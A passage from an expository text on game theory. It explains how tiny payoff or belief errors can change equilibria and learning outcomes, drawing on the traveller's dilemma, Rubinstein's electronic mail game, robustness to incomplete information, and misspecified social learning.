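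Choosing at random between several amounts doesn't help. Let m_A and m_B be the highest amounts that players A and B ever name, and suppose m_A is at least as high as m_B and above zero. If m_B is zero, A loses 2p whenever she names m_A, so she would do better to name zero. If m_B is above zero, she can replace m_A with m′ = m_B − 0.01.

| B names | A gets by naming m_A | A gets by naming m′ |
|---|---|---|
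| less than m′ | B's amount − 0.02 | B's amount − 0.02 |
| m′ | m′ − 0.02 | m′ |
| m_B | m_B at most | m_B + 0.01 |

A never loses by the change, and she gains whenever B names m_B, which sometimes happens. So no equilibrium can include an amount above zero. Zero is also the cautious choice, because it is the only amount that can never lose money.

Armstrong's game is a variant of the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. In Basu's Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma*, an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two passengers, Lucy and Pete. The manager doesn't know what the antiques cost, so he asks each passenger to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. He pays both the lower number, plus $2 for whoever wrote it and minus $2 for the other. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, she gets $48 and he gets $44. The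 only Nash equilibrium is for both to write 2, although they would get $100 each if both wrote 100.

Armstrong's numbers make the contrast starker. Basu's bonus is a fiftieth of the highest possible claim, while Armstrong's is a fifty-millionth.

### The one-penny threshold

Let t be the payment from the higher bidder to the lower one. A player who undercuts a tie by a penny gives up that penny and earns t. A larger undercut gives up more but earns the same t, so the best undercut is always a penny.

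| Payment t | Gain from undercutting a tie by a penny | Ties that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5p | −0.5p | all 100,000,001 |
| 1p | 0 | all 100,000,001 |
| 1.5p | 0.5p | only £0 |
| 2p | 1p | only £0 |

Suppose someone designs the game with a 1p bonus, hoping that both players will name £1,000,000. That is an equilibrium, and the one both players like best. But if each player also gets a penny's worth of pleasure from underbidding the other, the bonus is worth 2p to them, and the only equilibrium is for both to name £0. The designer has misjudged the payoffs by at most a penny, but has predicted £1,000,000 instead of £0.

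The bad equilibrium, two bids of zero, already existed when the payment was 1p. The extra penny only eliminates the hundred million other equilibria, just as the donor's £1 eliminated every accurate prediction except £0.

With a payment of 0.5p, the tie at £1,000,000 is a strict equilibrium, but a player who undercuts loses only half a penny. The tie is therefore guaranteed to remain an equilibrium only if payoff errors are below a quarter of a penny. Raising the maximum to a billion pounds would not change this margin.

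The threshold is a penny because bids are in whole pence. If players had to bid in whole pounds, the bonus would have to exceed £1 for undercutting to be profitable, so the 2p payment would be harmless. If they could bid any fraction of a penny, any bonus, however small, would make zero the only equilibrium, because a player could always undercut by less than the bonus. A designer who can't measure the players' incentives exactly could therefore protect the good outcome by requiring bids in round numbers.

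The temptation to undercut grows smoothly from zero as the bonus passes the threshold, even though the set of equilibria changes abruptly. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) measures how much the players would have to care about their combined payoff for the best outcome to be an equilibrium. If each adds a share α of the combined payoff to her own, and the bonus is b units, the smallest sufficient share is

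α = (b − 1) / 2.

With a 2p bonus, α is one half, because undercutting earns a player 1p but costs the pair 2p, so half of the joint loss cancels her gain. With a 1.1p bonus, an α of 5% is enough. When the bonus is just above the threshold, a slight concern for the other player restores the million-pound equilibrium.

*An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* (Iyer, Reyes and Killingback, 2014) discusses the minimum-effort game, which has a similar threshold. Two companies make parts for a joint product whose quality depends on the worse part. If each unit of effort costs c, and the companies choose efforts i and j, the first earns min(i, j) − ci. When c is 0.99, a company that does one unit less than its partner loses 1 and saves 0.99, so every common level of effort is an equilibrium. When c is 1.01, doing one unit less saves more than it loses, so only the lowest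 level is an equilibrium.

### One choice with large effects

Armstrong also gives a version with only two options. Take four amounts n0 < n1 < n2 < n3, where

n1 = n0 + ε and n3 = n2 + ε.

Each player names n1 or n2. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 names n2 | Player 2 names n1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names n2** | n2, n2 | n0, n3 |
| **Player 1 names n1** | n3, n0 | n1, n1 |

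A player earns an extra ε by naming n1, whatever the other player does. With n0 = £0, n2 = £1,000,000 and ε = £0.01, both players therefore name n1 and get a penny each, which is a penny more than the worst possible result. If both had named n2, each would have received £1,000,000.

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player has an action that is better for her whatever the other does, but both do worse if both take it than if neither does. The traveller's dilemma becomes one if Lucy and Pete can write only 2 or 3. By writing 2, Lucy gets $4 instead of $3 if Pete writes 3, and $2 instead of nothing if he writes 2. In the full game, 2 is no longer always best, because if Pete writes 100, Lucy's best number is 99.

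In Armstrong's two-option version, a player's choice changes her own payoff by a penny and the other player's by £1,000,000. A small private incentive can do enormous damage in a single step because the loss falls on the other player. The outcome also depends on the incentive's direction. If naming n1 cost a penny instead of earning one, both players would name n2, so an economist who got the sign wrong would misjudge the incentive by 2p and the result by almost £1,000,000.

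In Almost Free Lunches, a player who undercuts a tie by a penny costs the other only 3p, so a million-pound loss has to build up over many steps.

### A hundred million steps

The best response to any amount above zero is a penny less. If Lucy expects Pete to name £1,000,000, she names £999,999.99. If Pete expects that, he names £999,999.98. It takes 100 million such steps to reach zero, compared with 98 in Basu's original game.

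Each step down is worthwhile only if the other player has probably taken the one before. Suppose Lucy considers lowering her bid from £500 to £499.99. If Pete names £500, she gains a penny, and if he names £499.99, she gains 2p. If he names more than £500, she would have earned the bonus anyway, so going lower loses her a penny. If he names less than £499.99, it makes no difference. To bid zero, she has to believe that Pete will bid close to zero too, which he would do only if he believed the same about her.

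*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) describes this chain as a process of elimination. A rational player has no reason to name the highest amount. Once both players have ruled it out, they have no reason to name the next highest, and so on until only the two lowest are left. The players then face a prisoner's dilemma and choose the lower amount.

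The usual justification is that rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that both players are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on. Basu blames this assumption for the conflict between logic and intuition in his game in Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*. The game theorist Adam Brandenburger agrees that the game challenges Nash equilibrium, but argues in a letter published in Scientific American's *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory* that game theory itself is not at fault. The known conditions for Nash equilibrium are very strict and require much more than rational players.

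The collapse depends on the intermediate amounts. *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues, 2022) shows that any two neighbouring claims form a prisoner's dilemma, while two claims far enough apart form a *coordination game*, in which matching the other player is best. If the only permitted amounts were £0 and £1,000,000, a player would name £1,000,000 if she thought there was more than a one-in-50-million chance that the other player would too, since naming £0 would earn her at most 2p.

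Commitment also stops the repeated undercutting. If Lucy could name £1,000,000 first and show Pete that she couldn't change it, he would undercut her only once, by naming £999,999.99. He would get £1,000,000.01 and she would get £999,999.97. In Basu's game, Leonardos and Melolidakis find that the best commitment is to draw 97, 99 or 100 with equal probability. The other player responds with 99, and each gets $98.33 on average. Commitment doesn't help in Armstrong's two-option version, where the second player names n1 whatever the first has done.

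A mediator can also help if the players agree to follow his instructions before they hear them. Suppose he tosses a coin to decide whether both write 100 or both write 98. Each gets $99 on average, and neither could do better by refusing in advance and choosing her own number. If they heard the number before committing, each would want to undercut it.

Rivals who can see each other's moves may follow the chain without elaborate reasoning. Ramírez and colleagues mention price wars, in which firms undercut one another to gain market share. Iyer and colleagues cite the greater ani, a bird whose females sometimes share a nest. Each female at first throws out any eggs she finds and later switches to laying. If she switches after her nestmate, she can throw out eggs the nestmate has already laid. Each therefore has a reason to wait longer than the other, though both would raise more young if both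 switched early.

In a single round of Almost Free Lunches, by contrast, players have to reason through the whole descent to save at most a few pence. In experiments with small bonuses, most people stay well above the equilibrium.

### Responses that go only part of the way

A long chain of best responses doesn't necessarily carry a small incentive far. In a game from Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, two people work on a joint project. If they put in efforts a₁ and a₂, the first gets

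a₁(c + a₂) − a₁²,

where c is a positive constant, and the second gets the same with the roles reversed. The first person's best response is

a₁ = ½(c + a₂).

If c = 100, the only equilibrium is for both players to put in 100. A player who expects an effort of 200 puts in 150. The best response to 150 is 125, and to 125 it is 112.5. Each response halves the distance to the equilibrium, so the tenth is within 0.1 of it, and it hardly matters whether the other player has worked out an eleventh. In Almost Free Lunches, the hundred-millionth step is as large as the first, so a player who wants to undercut by exactly a penny has to know exactly where the other will stop.

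The difference is the slope of the best response, which has the same effect here as the slope of the donor's response map. Suppose each person on the project has to pay an extra 0.02 per unit of effort. The best response to any effort falls by 0.01, and because the slope is one half, the equilibrium falls by only twice that, to 99.98. In Almost Free Lunches the slope is 1, as it was for the original donor, and the players stop at £0 only because the rules don't allow a lower bid.

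## What if players are only almost certain that they share a model?

Game theorists usually assume that a game's payoffs and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Real players are rarely that certain about one another, so the assumption is usually at least slightly wrong.

A player's belief about the payoffs is a *first-order belief*. A belief about both the payoffs and the other player's first-order belief is a *second-order belief*, and so on. The whole sequence is a *belief hierarchy*. Two hierarchies can agree for the first hundred orders and then differ, and it isn't obvious whether the difference should affect anyone's actions.

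### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) gives an example in which it does. The version below uses payoffs from Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007). Two generals, Ann and Ben, each decide whether to attack or wait. Waiting always pays 0. Attacking pays θ if the other general also attacks and θ − 1 if the other waits, where θ is 0.4 on a good day and −0.4 on a bad day.

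| Payoff from attacking | Other general attacks | Other general waits |
|---|---|---|
| Good day | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Bad day | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Half of all days are good, and only Ann can see which kind of day it is. On a good day, her computer sends a message to Ben's. His computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a probability ε of getting lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

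On a good day, a general who thinks the other will attack with probability p expects 0.4p − 0.6(1 − p) = p − 0.6 from attacking, so attacking is worthwhile only if the general is at least 60% confident that the other will attack. If ε is exactly zero, the exchange on a good day never ends, and it is common knowledge that the day is good. It is then an equilibrium for both generals to attack on good days.

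If ε is above zero, neither general ever attacks. The proof is by induction.

1. On a bad day Ann waits, because attacking loses whatever Ben does.
2. If Ben gets no message, either the day is bad or the first message got lost. The probability of a bad day is 1/(1 + ε), which is at least one half. Attacking would cost him 1.4 on a bad day and earn him at most 0.4 on a good one, so he waits.
3. If Ann has sent one message and had no reply, either her message got lost, with probability ε, or Ben's reply did, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that Ben got nothing is therefore ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε), which is more than one half. Since Ben waits if he got nothing, Ann can't be 60% confident that he will attack, so she waits.
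4. If Ben has sent one reply and heard nothing more, the same calculation makes it more likely than not that his reply got lost. Ann waits in that case, so he waits too, and the argument continues for any number of messages.

With ε at 1%, the computers send an average of 100 messages on a good day. Both generals then know that the day is good, know that the other knows, and so on for about a hundred levels, but they still wait. A more reliable network lengthens the exchange but doesn't help, because a general whose last message goes unanswered always thinks it slightly more likely that the message was lost than that the reply was.

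*Faulty Communication* shows that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic. It also holds for larger groups that meet publicly but never all together, and may hold when players choose whether to communicate.

### Confidence at every level at once

Suppose instead that a mediator sees whether the day is good and, if so, sends each general one message. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the other. A general who receives a message is 99% sure that the other did too, so each can attack on receiving one, and they attack together on 98% of good days. With these payoffs, the generals can coordinate this way at any loss rate up to 40%. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) analyses a variant with a mediator and similarly finds that the generals can coordinate if the loss rate is below a limit set by the payoffs.

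Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced *common p-belief*, which separates the two cases. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p that the event is true and that everyone believes it to that degree, and so on.

We can check this infinite list in one step. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. If a p-evident event happens, and everyone gives E a probability of at least p whenever it does, then E is common p-belief. In the mediator's case, "both generals received the message" is 0.99-evident, so when both receive it, it is common 0.99-belief that the day is good. In the e-mail game, that is never common p-belief for p of one half or more, because each general thinks the last message probably didn't arrive.

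A strict equilibrium survives under common p-belief if p is close enough to 1. Each player would lose by switching, so for some p below 1, each player's action is still best if the others play their parts with probability at least p. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) gives a short proof. It requires everyone to play the equilibrium whenever it is common p-belief that the payoffs are as described, and lets them reach any equilibrium in other situations. Whenever the requirement applies to a player, she believes with probability at least p that it applies to the others too, so she would choose the same action without it. If the payoffs are nearly always common p-belief, the players nearly always play the original equilibrium.

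Common belief requires more than each chain of beliefs being strong separately. Ann may be 99% sure that Ben is 99% sure that she is 99% sure the day is good, and the same may hold for every longer chain. But someone can be 99% sure of each of many statements without being 99% sure that they are all true. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* shows that an event can almost always meet the 99% standard for every chain separately and yet never be common 51%-belief.

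### Which equilibria survive rare exceptions?

A modeller may know that the payoffs are nearly always as described, but not what the players believe about one another. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, asked which equilibria are safe to predict in that case. They compare the original game with every game that has the same players and actions and in which, with probability 1 − ε, all players know that their own payoffs are the original ones. Otherwise, the payoffs can be anything. An equilibrium is *robust to incomplete information* if, for small enough ε, every such game has an equilibrium with nearly the same distribution of actions.

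The e-mail game above isn't close to the good-day game in this sense, because half the days are bad. But suppose only 1% of days are bad and 1% of messages get lost. If Ben gets no message, the probability of a bad day is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.5025,

so he still waits, and the rest of the induction is unchanged. On 98% of days both generals know that the payoffs are those of a good day, but they never attack. Attacking together is therefore not robust, although it is a strict equilibrium of the good-day game. An error of less than 0.2 in every payoff could not have removed it. Here the payoffs change by 0.8, but only on rare days, and the fear of those days affects what the generals do on all the others.

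Kajii and Morris found a condition that rules this out. An equilibrium is *p-dominant*, for a list of probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, if each player i's action is best whenever she assigns probability at least pᵢ to the others playing their equilibrium actions. An equilibrium is robust if it is p-dominant for probabilities that add up to less than 1.

In the generals' game, each general needs a confidence of 1 − θ that the other will attack before attacking himself, so attacking together is robust if 2(1 − θ) is below 1, that is, if θ is above one half. Waiting requires a confidence of θ that the other will wait, so it is robust if θ is below one half. The robust equilibrium is therefore to wait when θ is 0.4 and to attack when θ is 0.7. Nearly every game with two players and two actions has exactly one robust equilibrium.

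Their proof also shows how much a small doubt can grow. Suppose that with probability D at least one general doesn't know that the payoffs are those of the good-day game, and let p = 1 − θ be below one half. Then there is an equilibrium in which both attack with probability at least

1 − D(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

The table applies this formula when D is 1%.

| Value of θ | Confidence needed to attack | Both can attack with probability at least |
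|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 98.25% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 97% |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 or more | no guarantee |

The multiplier grows without limit as p approaches one half, much as the donor's did when the slope of his response map approached 1.

A game's only equilibrium may not be robust, even if it is strict. In an example from Kajii and Morris, three players each choose heads, tails or safe. A player who chooses safe always gets ¼. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if her target chooses the opposite face, −1 if her target chooses the same face and 0 if her target chooses safe. Player 1's target is player 3, player 2's is player 1, and player 3's is player 2.

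In the only equilibrium, everyone plays safe. If player 1 sometimes played heads but never tails, player 2 would never play heads, so player 3 would never play tails. Player 1 would then have no reason to play heads. The same argument rules out playing tails but never heads. Player 1 would play both heads and tails only if player 3 were equally likely to play either, and then she would average 0, less than the ¼ she gets from playing safe.

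Suppose there is a very small chance that player 3 has payoffs that make heads her best choice whatever the others do. Kajii and Morris arrange the players' information so that player 1 can be at least two-thirds sure that player 3 has these payoffs. Player 1 then plays tails, for an expected payoff of at least ⅓. In another situation, player 2 is at least two-thirds sure that player 1 is in that position, so he plays heads. In the next, player 3 plays tails, and so on through every situation that can arise. Nobody plays safe, however small the original chance. At each step the best choice beats the next best by at least 1/12, so the result doesn't depend on players caring about tiny gains.

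This failure doesn't hurt the players. As the chance of the odd payoffs shrinks to zero, each player's average payoff approaches ⅓, which is more than the equilibrium payoff. But the modeller wrongly predicted that everyone would play safe.

The chain requires an unlimited number of possible situations and information that overlaps from one player to the next. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium is robust if the number of situations has a fixed limit or if the players' signals about payoffs are independent.

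### Differences at very high orders

Weinstein and Yildiz allow exceptions that aren't rare. Suppose the bad days in the e-mail game become excellent days, with θ = 1.2, when Ann attacks whatever Ben does. Her computer still sends its first message only when θ is 0.4, and half of all messages now get lost. If Ben gets no message, he is two-thirds sure that the day is excellent and that Ann will attack, so he attacks. If Ann has sent one message and had no reply, she is two-thirds sure that Ben got nothing and will attack. That is more than the 60% she needs, so she attacks too. The argument continues as before, and both generals now attack when θ is 0.4.

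A general who has sent or received twenty messages must wait in the original game but must attack in this version. In both cases, the general knows that θ is 0.4 and has the same knowledge of the other general's knowledge through twenty levels.

The second general's position arises only about once in a million games. Kajii and Morris's test would exclude this version because half its days are excellent. Weinstein and Yildiz argue that many real situations have no earlier stage at which anyone could calculate such odds. People already have particular beliefs, and a modeller wants to know what they will do given those beliefs.

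Their theorem extends the example to almost any game. An action is *rationalizable* if it survives the repeated removal of every action that isn't a best response to some belief about the remaining actions. For the generals, attacking and waiting are both rationalizable when θ is commonly known to be 0.4. The theorem assumes *richness*, meaning that each action would be the best choice under some possible payoffs, whatever the others did. If an action is rationalizable for a player in a model with finitely many possible payoffs and belief hierarchies, then there is another hierarchy, as close as desired to hers up to any chosen order, for which that action is the only rationalizable one.

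The proof replaces players whose choices depend on what they expect others to do with players who are certain that one action is best regardless. Ann might attack because she expects Ben to attack, and she might expect that because she thinks he expects her to attack. The proof replaces this Ben with one who is certain that attacking is best whatever she does. Ann's beliefs about θ and about Ben's action stay the same, but attacking is now her only reasonable choice. Making the replacement further along the chain of expectations leaves more orders of her beliefs unchanged.

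A more natural example, which Weinstein and Yildiz adapt from work by Morris and Shin, uses a public forecast. Each general measures θ privately with a small error and attacks if the reading exceeds a cutoff. Without a forecast, a general whose reading is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower. The expected payoff from attacking is then θ − ½, so the cutoff must be ½. The forecast is much less accurate than the private readings, but it can move the cutoff a long way. With the error sizes in their example, as all the errors become very small, a forecast of 1 lowers the cutoff to about 0.05 and a forecast of 0 raises it to about 0.95. If θ is 0.4, both generals attack after the first forecast and wait after the second. The forecast barely changes what they think about θ, but it changes what they do because each knows that the other has seen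 it.

Economists often choose among rationalizable outcomes by adding a principle, such as picking the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The theorem implies that a prediction made this way is robust to small errors about beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable outcome, so the principle adds no robust predictions. Weinstein and Yildiz extend the result to repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*. They show that for any feasible payoffs that give all players at least what they could secure alone, some nearby beliefs make those payoffs the only rationalizable ones.

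The richness assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, considers it an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. For example, if everyone knows that no general would attack alone, the version with excellent days is impossible, so a modeller can ignore it.

### Two measures of distance

Weinstein and Yildiz treat two belief hierarchies as close if they nearly agree up to some high order, however much they differ beyond it. They justify this by arguing that a modeller can observe only finitely many orders of belief, and that people probably haven't worked out the rest themselves.

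Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs*, use a stricter measure. For two players' beliefs at order k, let d_k be the smallest δ such that, for every event, the probability under one belief is at most δ more than the probability under the other that something within δ of the event happens. The distance between the two hierarchies is the largest gap at any order,

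d = sup_k d_k,

so a difference at the millionth order counts as much as one at the first.

In *Uniform topologies on types*, Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2010) showed that being close to common knowledge in this sense amounts to having common p-belief with p close to 1. For a general who receives the mediator's message, the distance from common knowledge of a good day is 0.01. In the original e-mail game, the distance is 1/(2 − ε), however many messages have arrived. Making the network more reliable lowers it towards one half, but never below that.

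With this measure, behaviour is continuous. If hierarchies approach a limit, the actions that are rationalizable at the limit are nearly rationalizable at hierarchies close to it, meaning that players who choose them give up very little, and the reverse also holds. Chen and colleagues proved that closeness at every order is necessary and sufficient for this continuity to hold at the same rate in all games with payoffs in a fixed range. A somewhat weaker condition is enough for continuity in each game separately.

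The generals with a hundred messages are therefore very close to common knowledge by the weaker measure but far from it by the stricter one. Only closeness by the stricter measure guarantees similar behaviour, and no finite list of questions to the players could establish it. A modeller could ask Ann what she thinks Ben believes, and what she thinks he thinks she believes, but there would always be higher levels of belief left to ask about.

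A public event, such as an announcement, can create confidence at every order of belief, provided everyone who hears it is confident that everyone else heard it too. When people get their information privately and one after another, there may be no such event. The safer predictions are then equilibria that require little confidence in the other players, such as attacking when θ is 0.7.

Even closeness at every order does not guarantee robustness when players keep learning from results they jointly produce. Murooka and Yamamoto (2025) show this in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, using players whose hierarchies are close by the stricter measure.

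## Why can a tiny error about other people ruin learning?

People often judge a product by how many others use it, but other people's choices reflect their tastes as well as their information. Anyone who misjudges those tastes draws slightly wrong conclusions from what others do. Frick and colleagues (2020) prove that when everyone learns from everyone else, an arbitrarily small misjudgement like this can leave a whole population certain of the same falsehood.

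Suppose a new sweetener goes on sale, and its effects on health will take decades to appear. Its safety ω is between 0 and 1. People differ in how much they like it, and someone with taste θ uses it if θ plus its expected safety exceeds 1. Each person forms one private, unreliable impression of the research when the sweetener comes out. After that, they learn only by meeting one random person a day and seeing whether that person uses it.

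If everyone were certain that the safety was ω, people with tastes below the cutoff θ*(ω) = 1 − ω would avoid the sweetener. Let F(θ) be the share of people with tastes below θ. The share of avoiders is then F(θ*(ω)), which falls as ω rises.

When everyone knows F, everyone eventually learns ω. A safer sweetener makes a better first impression, so more people use it on the first day. People who meet these users think better of the sweetener, so the share of users stays higher on every later day. After enough meetings, each person can work out how safe the sweetener is from the share of users among the people they have met.

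### A condition that leaves out the truth

Now suppose people think the distribution of tastes is F̂ instead of F, and think that everyone agrees about this. If they all become certain of some safety level ω̂, they expect a share F̂(θ*(ω̂)) of the people they meet to be avoiders. The actual share is F(θ*(ω̂)). If the two differed, a slightly higher or lower safety level would fit their observations better, so they couldn't stay certain of ω̂ unless it was already at the end of the range. In the long run, therefore,

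F̂(θ*(ω̂)) = F(θ*(ω̂)).

The true safety ω doesn't appear in this equation, although it did in the one for the overconfident man and the other single learners. Here, each person gets only one impression of the research, and thousands of observations of other people eventually outweigh it. Those people's choices depend on ω only through their beliefs, which they formed in the same way.

If F̂ is correct, every ω̂ satisfies the equation, and first impressions determine which one people reach. An error in F̂ can eliminate nearly all of these solutions, as the donor's £1 did in the charity example.

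For example, suppose tastes range evenly from −0.5 to 1.5, so that a quarter of people would never use the sweetener and another quarter always would. People slightly underestimate this variety and think the range is −0.45 to 1.45. If everyone believes the safety is ω̂, the actual and expected shares of avoiders are

(1.5 − ω̂)/2 and (1.45 − ω̂)/1.9.

These never differ by more than 1.3 percentage points, but they are equal only when ω̂ = 0.5.

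To check that beliefs move towards 0.5, consider a simplified version that Frick and colleagues also use. In each round, everyone sees what the whole population does and adopts the safety level that best explains it. Suppose the true safety is 0.9 and people start by believing this. They expect 28.9% of people to be avoiders but see 30%, so they lower their estimate to 0.88. At that estimate they expect 30%, but because they have all become more cautious, 31% now avoid the sweetener. In general, a belief of ω leads to a new belief of

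ω′ = 0.025 + 0.95ω,

which is 5% closer to 0.5. The same thing happens whatever the true safety is. Once people reach 0.5, half of those they meet are avoiders, as they expect, and nothing they see gives them a reason to doubt their view of other people's tastes.

If people overestimated the variety of tastes by the same amount, 0.5 would still solve the equation, but it would be unstable. Each round would move beliefs 5% further from 0.5, until they reached 0 or 1.

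### Three results

The first theorem in the 2020 paper is that this can happen however small the error is. For every true distribution F and every safety level ω̂, there is a perceived distribution as close to F as desired that makes nearly everyone certain of ω̂, whatever the true level is. In the example, a perceived range only 0.1% too narrow would still lead to 0.5, and a range too narrow around some other point would lead to another level.

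This is worse than anything that can happen to people with a correct model. They may all make the same mistake by following one another, but a Bayesian with a correct model who is 99% sure of something is right 99% of the time. Such people therefore can't all become certain of 0.5 regardless of the truth.

Not every error does this much damage. The second theorem covers any error for which F and F̂ cross only finitely many times over the relevant range. Beliefs then settle on one of a finite number of levels, and a higher true safety never leads to a lower belief. When people overestimate the variety of tastes, for instance, they should end up certain of 0 if the true safety is below about one half and certain of 1 if it is above. They learn roughly which half of the range the truth lies in and nothing more. (Frick and colleagues prove this pattern for the simplified version and conjecture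 it for the full model.)

The direction of the error matters too. Suppose people overestimate the share of avoiders by one percentage point at every level of belief, perhaps because they don't realise that the manufacturer pays some users. They keep meeting more users than they expect, so they raise their estimate, by 0.02 a round in the simplified version, until they are certain the sweetener is perfectly safe. The same can happen when people know everyone's tastes but slightly underestimate how much more visible users are than avoiders.

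According to the third theorem, if there are finitely many possible states, people learn the truth as long as their error is below some positive threshold, but this threshold shrinks to zero as the number of states grows. In the example, someone who believes the safety level is 1 finds that 0.975 would fit the data slightly better. If the only other possible levels are 0.9 and below, 1 is still the best explanation, so they keep believing it. The table assumes equally spaced levels from 0 to 1.

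| Possible safety levels | Final belief if the true level is 1 and the perceived range is 5% too narrow | Largest harmless underestimate of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | about 10% |
| 101 | about 0.6 | about 1% |
| 1,001 | about 0.51 | about 0.1% |
| every number from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | none |

Frick and colleagues conclude that a consumer agency or a central bank may do better to publish vague information. If the agency only gives the sweetener a grade from 0 to 10, people can't learn its exact safety, but they are more likely to learn the right grade.

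All these results describe what happens as the number of observations goes to infinity, so people who misjudge others may be better off if they stop meeting before the error builds up.

The build-up can be extremely slow because, in the full model, people give weight to everything they have ever seen, not just to the latest round. Frick and colleagues' approximation for late periods implies that the distance from 0.5 shrinks roughly like t^(−0.05) after t days, so halving it requires a history about a million times longer. People who relied mainly on recent observations would reach 0.5 much sooner.

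### Putting the truth back into the equation

The truth affects long-run beliefs again if some people's choices keep depending on it directly. Suppose a share s of the population judges tastes correctly and also knows how many others don't, and what those others believe. These people can correct for everyone else's mistake, so they learn ω. The others still think that everyone shares their own view, and their beliefs now settle where

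F̂(θ*(ω̂)) = (1 − s)F(θ*(ω̂)) + sF(θ*(ω)).

The table solves this equation for a true safety of 1.

| Share who judge tastes correctly | Others' final belief if the perceived range is 5% too narrow | Others' final belief if it is 0.1% too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.995 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.999 |

In every row except the first, a smaller error brings the final belief closer to the truth. When only 1% judge tastes correctly, the error must be tiny for the final belief to be nearly right. The accuracy of the final belief depends on the size of the error relative to the influence of the truth.

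Sophisticated people are a fragile source of that influence, though. Suppose they think the share of mistaken people is m̂ when it is really m. Let A be the share of mistaken people who avoid the sweetener in the long run, and let B be the share of sophisticated people who do. The sophisticated expect m̂A + (1 − m̂)B avoiders and see mA + (1 − m)B. These are equal only if

(m̂ − m)(A − B) = 0.

If m̂ is even slightly wrong, A must equal B. Away from the ends of the range, both groups then hold the same belief, and the outcome is the same as if everyone were mistaken.

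New evidence about the sweetener itself is more reliable. If everyone receives a fresh private signal about its safety every day, a small error about tastes causes only a small error in the final belief. But if these signals are weak enough, people can still end up very far from the truth. By contrast, if people in this model know everyone's tastes and only slightly misinterpret their first impressions, they end up only slightly wrong.

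### When small errors are harmless

By contrast, Bohren and Hauser (2021) prove in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* that if everyone's model is approximately correct, everyone learns the truth with probability 1. In their setting, people act one after another, each sees all earlier actions, and there are only two possible states.

Their result depends on some people being independent, which means that they ignore what others do and act only on their own signals. Everyone else must also believe that such people exist. Some choices then continue to reflect new information, however convinced the rest of the population becomes.

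Suppose the sweetener is either safe or harmful, and one person in five is independent. Everyone thinks an independent person's own reading of the research is right 75% of the time. If the sweetener is harmful and everybody else is certain of this, the only users are independent people who have misread the research, who make up 5% of the population. If it were safe but everybody else still thought it harmful, 15% would use it.

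An observer can therefore compare a prediction of 5% use if the sweetener is harmful with one of 15% if it is safe. Each user she sees triples her odds that it is safe, and each avoider multiplies them by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. If fewer than 9.2% of people use it, the odds fall on average, and a correct belief that it is harmful can last.

A false belief that the sweetener is safe can't sustain itself. Even if everyone else is certain that the harmful sweetener is safe, 15% of people avoid it, whereas the observer would expect 5% if it were safe. The observer's odds that it is safe fall on average whenever more than 9.2% of people avoid it, so they fall in this case.

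These margins protect people from small errors. Suppose everyone thinks independent people use a harmful sweetener 25% of the time, but independent people are in fact biased in favour of the sweetener. The table shows what happens if the true figure is higher than 25%.

| How often independent people use a harmful sweetener | What other people come to believe |
|---|---|
| less than 46% | it is harmful |
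| 46% to 54% | their beliefs never settle |
| more than 54% | it is safe |

In the middle row, there are too many users for people to stay certain that the sweetener is harmful and too many avoiders for them to stay certain that it is safe.

If only one person in 500 were independent, the observer would have to distinguish between 0.05% and 0.15% of people using the sweetener. An additional 0.05% who used it for reasons nobody knew about would be enough to make the correct belief unstable. With no independent people, the two predictions would be identical once everyone else was certain, and any error could determine which one the observer came to believe.

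### When new information dries up

Frick and colleagues' later paper on belief convergence (2023) finds that when everyone sees the same actions, learning can fail even with finitely many states if there are no independent people or other continuing source of information. So having only two states doesn't by itself explain why small errors do no harm in Bohren and Hauser's model. Learning can fail because, as people become more certain, their actions depend more on what everyone already knows and less on their own signals. Each new action therefore reveals less, and people know this. A slight mistake in how they interpret actions can then outweigh the remaining information, as it did for the woman who sought less feedback as she grew sure of her ability.

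Whether the mistake does harm can depend on its direction. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, study people who see all earlier choices and misjudge how well informed their predecessors were. There are two states, and very strong private signals are possible but rare. For small q, the chance that a signal alone would make someone assign a probability below q to one of the states is roughly proportional to q^α, so a higher α means strong signals are rarer. People know their own signals but think everyone else's exponent is α̂.

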